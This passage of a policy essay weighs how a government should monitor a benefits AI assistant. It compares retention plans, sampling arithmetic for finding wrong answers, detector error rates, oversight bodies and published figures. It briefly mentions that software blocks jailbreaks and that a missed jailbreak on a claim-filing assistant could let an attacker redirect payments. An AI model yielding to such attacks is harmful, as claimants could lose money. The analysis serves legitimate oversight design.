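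Linking records has its largest effect on scale. The appeals court in Washington objected that the IRS's procedure handled millions of records without individual review, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). An investigator who had to justify each address separately could not have requested 1.28 million addresses.

Function creep can stop early or skip a step. TraceTogether never got past the second step, even though Singapore's Parliament had formally approved police access. British councils made surveillance routine without linking any databases, because each council could authorise its own surveillance. An AI assistant that stores questions with an account code has completed the first step on the day it launches.

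### How each safeguard did

A legal ban with penalties worked in Australia, and Singapore's police made no further requests after Parliament passed its law. But the IRS sent the addresses even though American tax law makes wilful disclosure by officials punishable by prison. Penalties probably deter a clerk who is tempted to look up a neighbour, but they do less to deter staff carrying out an agreement that their superiors call lawful. The IRS was stopped because outsiders could sue. Germany's ban had another weakness, because the prosecutors who wanted the data also decided how strictly to read the law. A ban should therefore list its exceptions, as Singapore's does, and state that there are no others.

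Not holding the data was the most reliable protection. The Corona-Warn-App's servers had no list of contacts, so nobody could get one from them. For an assistant, the closest equivalents are the filters on users' phones and the sealed servers described earlier, but these also prevent staff from reading conversations they may need.

Early deletion protects people only from requests made after the data is gone. TraceTogether's 25-day limit would protect someone if the police opened an investigation two months later, but the Mainz police asked while the records were still recent. Early deletion also doesn't help with records that an agency needs for years, such as tax files.

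Separate custody worked poorly in both cases. The Mainz police had to go through the health office, which had to go through Luca's operator, but neither stopped the request. The tax records moved from one department to another and ended up on one employee's computer, according to FedScoop's *Judge blocks IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement* (2026). Dividing a log between two teams adds someone who could refuse a request, but this helps little unless that person knows the rules, can check why someone wants the data, and won't lose their job for refusing.

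Setting an end date means the data is eventually deleted, but someone has to choose the date. Singapore's law left it to a minister, who switched the system off almost three years later. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the state cancelled its Luca contract and the rules requiring contact lists lapsed in March 2022. The justice minister then pointed out that there was nothing left to misuse. Monitoring of a benefits assistant has no natural end point like the end of a pandemic, so it could instead lapse every year unless someone outside the team reviews what it found and renews it.

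Publishing the number of requests lets outsiders notice the fourth step while it is happening, though it doesn't block any requests. Singapore released its figure only when members of Parliament asked, and Singh proposed that the police publish such counts regularly in their annual report. A useful count for an assistant would include requests received, requests refused and people affected, since a single request can cover a million people. These figures should be published even when they are zero.

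### The murder inquiry

Refusing data to the police can also hurt people. K Shanmugam, Singapore's law and home affairs minister, asked Parliament to imagine a murder in which the police chose not to seek relevant information from TraceTogether. According to The Edge Singapore, he implied that the victim's family and the rest of the country would be angry. His ministry also gave the example of a terrorist attack, after which a list of the attacker's contacts might prevent another. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) concludes that denying the police all access would not be in the public interest.

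The argument for handing over a conversation to help catch a killer is strong in a single case. One person loses some privacy, while a killer who stays free may kill again, and it is hard to tell a bereaved family that a general principle matters more.

Singh replied that the police already have cameras, witnesses, and suspects' phones and laptops. He thought making their work more convenient might not justify losing the trust that contact tracing needed. The only request on record produced nothing, which supports his view, but that doesn't mean the next one would fail too. Singh's party still voted for the law, because without it the police could have used the data to investigate any offence.

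Police access can also discourage people from giving accurate information. In Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro's *Polizei sollte auf Corona-Gästelisten nur mit richterlichem Beschluss zugreifen*, Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection commissioner, who also investigated the Mainz case, warned that many guests would stop giving their real names if officers used guest lists to find witnesses to petty crimes. The lists would then be useless to both doctors and detectives. The commissioner thought a judge's order might justify access in cases of murder or manslaughter.

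That compromise suits a benefits assistant. The department should produce a named suspect's conversations if a judge orders it to in a murder case, and its privacy notice should have warned users that this could happen. The argument doesn't justify searching everyone's questions for certain words, because nearly all the people exposed would have nothing to do with the crime. It also doesn't justify keeping conversations the service no longer needs in case one turns out to matter, because a department that deletes them on schedule isn't refusing the police anything.

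## A worked decision for a benefits assistant

Suppose a government must choose how to monitor a national benefits assistant it is about to open. The assistant explains published guidance and has no access to anyone's claim. As in the earlier examples, it receives 1,000,000 questions a month. Twenty of each month's questions are dangerous, which here means the writer may be about to seriously injure someone, such as a benefits office manager. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

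Some protections are the same whatever the department decides. Software blocks jailbreaks and offers a helpline to anyone who mentions suicide, and testers look for wrong answers with invented questions. The department is choosing between four plans for everything else:

- **Plan A:** software counts flags and subjects, and deletes each question after answering it.
- **Plan B:** software checks every question, but the department keeps only the flagged ones and a random 1,000 a month, for 30 days.
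- **Plan C:** the department keeps every question for 30 days.
- **Plan D:** the department keeps every question for 12 months.

Plans C and D use the same detector as plan B, and in all three, staff read every flagged question and the random 1,000.

### The four plans compared

| Plan | Questions held at once | Harmless questions staff read each month | Dangerous questions found | Dangerous questions missed | Openness to later misuse |
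|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Very low, since only totals exist |
| B | About 6,000 | About 6,000 | 18 | 2 | Limited, but most of the log is questions marked as suspicious |
| C | 1 million | About 6,000, and staff could open the rest | 18 | 2, unless a later search finds them | High, since it covers everyone's past month |
| D | 12 million | About 6,000, and staff could open the rest | 18 | 2, unless a later search finds them | Very high, since it covers a year of everyone's questions |

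Plans C and D find no dangerous questions that plan B misses, because under plan B the software already checks every question on arrival. A bigger log only lets staff go back to old questions. They could look up what someone arrested for attacking a benefits office asked the month before, or run an improved detector on past questions. Both could occasionally help, but the attack may already have happened by then, and the department will have stored 999,980 harmless questions a month to make these searches possible.

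Plan B's log is small, but it is worse for privacy per record than the other plans' logs. About 5,000 of its 6,000 questions are harmless ones that software flagged as possible threats, and a fraud team or a hostile reader would want flagged questions most. The department doesn't need to keep the harmless ones for the full 30 days. If reviewers check each flag within two days and delete harmless questions at once, the log will hold about 330 flagged questions at a time.

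Real services resemble the larger plans. GOV.UK Chat is close to plan D. GSA treats the raw prompts in its staff assistant much as plan C would, although it keeps redacted copies for longer. Buckinghamshire Council describes something nearer to plan B in *Privacy for our AI Chatbot and Webchat*. It says it normally keeps a summary of what a person said and a full copy only "where appropriate". The same notice says the council can hold a transcript of the web chat and an AI-chosen label marking the conversation as positive, neutral or negative. A resident couldn't tell from the notice how often the council keeps the whole text.

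For this assistant, plan B is better than C and D on almost any view of how much privacy matters, because the millions of extra records add so little. Choosing between A and B is harder.

### How many conversations to read

The random 1,000 is there to find wrong answers that the testers missed. If a fault spoils a share r of all answers, the chance that n random conversations contain no case of it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that has to fall to 5%:

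(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/r

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A fault in 1% of answers therefore takes about 300 conversations to find, and a fault in one answer in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Medical researchers plan trials the same way. *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children* reports a flu vaccine trial in which a group of 300 had a 95.1% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one child in 100.

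Plan B samples 1,000 conversations a month, so it will probably catch any fault that affects at least one answer in 333 within the first month. A fault in one answer in 10,000 gives 100 people a month the wrong answer, but a month's sample has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take two and a half years of sampling. Staff can still delete the conversations every 30 days during that time, as long as they keep a tally of what they found.

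Each wrong answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, so on average about 1,000 people will receive the wrong answer before a reviewer sees a case, however common or rare the fault is. Reading 10,000 conversations a month would reduce that to about 100 people, but reviewers would then read the questions of 9,000 more people every month.

Sampling by subject is often a better use of the same effort. Suppose 2% of questions are about carers and the assistant gets a tenth of those wrong. These errors make up 0.2% of all answers, so the team would have to read about 1,500 conversations from across the service to find as many of them as it would in 30 conversations about carers. Plan B could reserve part of its 1,000 for subjects where the rules have just changed.

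The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong answer they read. If they notice only half of the wrong answers, they need to read twice as many answers. The team also can't work out how common a fault is just from finding it. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that when the true rate is 1%, it takes almost 30,000 observations to rule out a rate above 1.1% with 95% confidence. That is a hundred times as many as it takes to see one case.

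A clean sample also doesn't rule out rare faults. If staff read 1,000 conversations and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that any given type of fault affects fewer than 0.3% of answers, which still allows up to 3,000 wrong answers a month. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns drug-safety staff of the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial.

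### Changing the assumptions

Nobody knows before launch how many dangerous questions will arrive, or how well the detector will work on real users. The next table shows how changes in those numbers affect plan B. The second check, described earlier, keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

| Assumption | Dangerous questions found | Harmless flags staff read | Harmless flags for each dangerous question found |
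|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 18 of 20 | About 5,000 | About 280 |
| With a second check | About 16 of 20 | About 100 | 6 |
| Ten times as many dangerous questions | 180 of 200 | About 5,000 | 28 |
| Ten times as many, with a second check | About 162 of 200 | About 100 | Fewer than 1 |
| A tenth as many, with a second check | Fewer than 2 of 2 | About 100 | About 62 |

If dangerous questions were ten times as common, plan B would be much easier to defend, because with a second check most flags would be right. There would still be no reason to move to plan C, because the questions that the detector misses would sit unread in plan C's log too. If dangerous questions were instead ten times rarer, staff would find one or two a month, and a department might reasonably switch off the threat detector and keep only the random sample.

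**A better detector** strengthens the case for plan B over all three alternatives. With the second check, the department would hold about 1,100 questions instead of 6,000, most of them from the random sample. A much worse detector would favour plan A. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless questions, staff would have to read 50,000 false alarms a month, which would take about 2,500 hours at three minutes each.

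**An assistant that files claims.** GOV.UK Chat takes no actions for its users, and under "Appeals and review" the Government Digital Service states that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. The department couldn't say the same of an assistant that submitted claims, so it would need to keep a record of what the assistant entered for at least the 13 months in which a claimant can ask to make a late challenge. If 50,000 conversations a month ended in a claim, it would hold 650,000 records after 13 months. The preferred plan would become plan B plus these records, with the conversation text available to the claimant but closed to staff unless the claimant complains. A missed jailbreak would also matter far more, because an attacker might be able to redirect someone's payments.

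**A service for refugees or victims of abuse.** Suppose a service like this receives 20,000 questions a month. A small service needs as large a sample as a big one, so staff would still need 300 conversations to find a 1% fault, and a sample of 1,000 would include one question in 20. The detector would also make more mistakes, because many users would be describing violence that someone else had committed. If it flagged 5% of harmless questions, staff would read about a tenth of all questions, compared with 0.6% in the national service.

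These users also have more to lose. A refugee may fear the department itself, and an abusive partner may look at a user's phone. The October 2025 privacy notice from the Government Digital Service suggests that people who share a device may wish to clear their chat history, but that doesn't delete the copy on the server. Plan A is the better choice here. It saves no history, has a button that connects the user to a trained person, and limits quality checks to conversations that users have volunteered. It will miss anyone in danger who doesn't press the button. The department should accept that risk only after asking organisations that work with refugees and abuse victims whether they agree.

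### Where the arithmetic stops

Without the second check, staff in the national service would read roughly 2,700 more questions from strangers for each extra threat they found. No formula can determine whether finding one more threat justifies reading that many questions.

Suppose we also guess that one threat in 100 would be carried out and that a warning would stop half of those. With the second check, plan B would prevent about one attack a year, and staff would read about 1,200 false alarms. Removing the check would prevent one more attack roughly every nine years, but staff would read nearly 60,000 more harmless questions every year. Most people would probably keep the check. There is more disagreement about whether preventing one attack a year justifies having a threat detector at all, and the answer would change if one threat in 10,000 would be carried out instead of one in 100.

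The detector could also harm people by discouraging them from asking questions. If it deterred 1% of questions, 120,000 a year would go unasked, and if one in 100 of those led to a missed payment, 1,200 people would lose money they were owed. There is no common unit for comparing 1,200 missed payments with an injured manager.

A department could also keep plan B's random sample and drop the threat detector. Staff would then have about a 2% chance each month of coming across any of the 20 threats. This is the version that fits the earlier comparison with a doctor. The detector is easier to defend if a flag usually leads to a quiet warning to the office rather than a police visit to a claimant.

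### Who should make the judgement

At present the decision may rest with whoever runs the service. The public record for GOV.UK Chat lists the "Director of Products and Services" as the senior responsible owner. A director may choose well, but would be blamed for a missed threat and would probably never hear from the thousands of people whose questions staff had read.

Britain has recently had to settle a similar question about bank accounts. The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most working-age benefits, order banks to search the accounts that receive certain benefits and report those that match a test, such as savings above £16,000. Like plan B's detector, this examines a great many people whom nobody suspects. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) divides the decisions among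 several people:

- A senior civil servant approves each order, after staff have recorded why it is necessary and proportionate.
- DWP starts with a small number of banks, partly to reduce false positives.
- Both Houses of Parliament must vote before DWP can extend the searches to another benefit.
- An independent reviewer reports every year on whether DWP obeyed the rules and whether the searches helped to find incorrect payments. DWP must publish the report.

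Ministers have the strongest claim to make the basic choice, since voters can remove them and they control the money for alternatives such as more helpline staff. They don't need to approve individual cases. Westminster Brief's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* records a debate in which a supporter of amendments on related fraud powers praised the changes for strengthening oversight by ministers and Parliament without drawing ministers into operational decisions. But ministers share the director's incentives, because an attack that monitoring might have prevented makes the news, while a false alarm almost never does.

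Regulators have less reason to fear blame for a missed attack, and they see many other services deal with the same problem. The Information Commissioner responded to the proposed bank searches in ICO's *Eligibility Verification Measure in the Public Authorities Bill* while Parliament was still considering them, which is the right time for such advice. But a regulator mainly decides whether a plan is lawful. Plan A and a careful version of plan B could both be lawful, and a regulator has no special authority to decide how many strangers' questions it is acceptable to examine to find one threat.

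Independent reviewers are best at finding out whether monitoring works. After the Snowden leaks, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014), the board couldn't identify one case involving a threat to the country in which the records had made a "concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. Reviewers of plan D should likewise ask whether its monitoring makes a concrete difference. The board's five members were divided, but it recommended ending the programme, which was all it had the power to do. By the board's later account, an appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the law didn't authorise the programme, and Congress passed a new law the next month, almost a year and a half after the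 board's report.

A reviewer also has to be hard to dismiss. The president has since fired two members of the same board without cause, and *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the courts to protect the board. The outlook is poor, because the Supreme Court has ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. British members of Parliament proposed requiring the minister to consult a House of Commons committee before appointing the reviewer of the bank searches. The government resisted this as unnecessary, pointing to a fair and public recruitment process, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Ninth sitting) Debate* (2025). A fair process helps, but the department under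 review would still have a large say in who reviews it.

**Public panels** come closest to asking the people who bear the costs. In 2026 the UK government convened up to 120 people to consider its digital identity plans. *People's Panel on Digital ID* (2026) explains that organisers wrote to thousands of randomly chosen households, then picked a broadly representative group from the volunteers. The members were to attend seven workshops, question officials and agree on recommendations, while an outside group checked that the material was balanced. According to Parallel Parliament's *Proof of Identity* (2026), the panel was due to finish on 21 June. The NAO's *Managing digital identity* notes that the government abandoned its proposals in July, though that doesn't show that the panel influenced the decision.

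Think Digital Partners' *Government warned digital ID fiasco damaged public trust* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs had already backed using such panels again. The committee also thought that the earlier plan for mandatory ID cards had needlessly harmed public confidence, which is a good argument for holding a panel before announcing a plan. For a benefits assistant, a panel that mirrors the whole population would contain too few claimants, so the organisers should recruit more. They should also include benefits office staff, since they are the people a missed threat would hurt.

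An ordinary consultation is a poor substitute. DWP consulted on its code for the bank searches together with two other codes, and its *Government response to PAFER consultation* reports 61 submissions in total. DWP's *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act* adds that officials didn't consider comments that disagreed with the Act itself. This was understandable because Parliament had already passed the Act, but it meant that nobody could use the consultation to argue that the searches weren't worth it.

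The best arrangement for the national assistant starts with a panel that considers the trade-off between privacy and safety, using numbers like those above. The minister would then choose a plan and publish the reasons, including any for rejecting the panel's advice. The regulator would check the plan before launch, and a reviewer whom the department can't dismiss would report after a year on whether it worked.

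### What the department should publish

Outsiders can't judge any of this without figures. GOV.UK Chat's public record gives the exact version of each model, but not the number of flags or the number of conversations staff opened. The table uses invented numbers to show what a quarterly report on plan B with a second check might contain.

| Figure | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
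| Questions received | 3,000,000 | The scale of the monitoring |
| Questions held on the last day, and the age of the oldest | 1,100; 30 days | Whether deletion works |
| Flags that staff read, and how many were harmless | 350; 300 | The precision of the detector |
| Test threats that the team sent, and how many the software caught | 200; 162 | How many real threats it probably misses |
| Flags that led to action | 14 warnings to offices, 3 police referrals | Whether the monitoring does any good |
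| Random conversations read, and faults found that testers had missed | 3,000; 4 | Whether the sample is still needed |
| People able to open the log, including contractors | 14 | Whether access is growing |
| Requests to see a user's identity, and refusals | 24; 4 | Whether the approval step is real |
| Outside requests for data, refusals, and people affected | 3; 2; 1 | Whether other agencies are starting to use the log |

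The test threats are the easiest item to leave out, but a department can learn how many threats its monitoring misses only by sending some itself, because the flags cover only what the monitoring caught. If it catches 162 of 200 test threats, the true detection rate is roughly 75% to 86%, provided the tests resemble what real people write.

The count of harmless flags depends on the review team's judgment, and a team that wanted to look useful could class more messages as worrying. The independent reviewer should therefore classify a sample of flags without seeing the team's verdicts. The published figures should cover the whole country, because reporting one police referral from Aldmoor would let people there guess who was referred. The department can keep the detector's exact rules secret and still publish its error rates, which don't help an attacker much.

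### When to cut back or extend

The clearest reason to cut back monitoring is a year in which no flag changed what anyone did. With a second check, plan B produces about 1,400 flags a year. If none of them proved useful, the department could apply the sampling rule in reverse and be 95% confident that fewer than one flag in 460 ever would. It should then switch off the threat detector. If testers keep finding the same faults before the random sample does, the department should shrink the sample. It should review everything it stores if outside requests for data rise or more people leave at the privacy screen.

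Monitoring may need to grow if the software starts missing many more test threats, if the sample keeps revealing faults that testers overlooked, or if the assistant gains a new power, such as filing claims. Any extension should be limited to the problem that prompted it. A run of wrong answers about carers justifies reading more questions about carers for a few months, but not keeping everyone's questions.

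After an attack by someone who had used the assistant, ministers will be under pressure to move to plan D. They should first ask whether a longer log would have changed what anyone did before the attack. If the software flagged the attacker's message and a reviewer dismissed it, the department needs better reviewers or a lower threshold for warning an office. If the software missed the message, the department needs a better detector.

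Before it starts monitoring, the department should write down the conditions under which it would stop. DWP's code requires a vote in Parliament to add a benefit to the bank searches, but it has no rule for ending them. It lists the reviewer's reports and the results of earlier searches as things DWP "may consider" before issuing a new order. If a reviewer found that the searches had achieved very little, DWP would still decide whether to take that finding into account.
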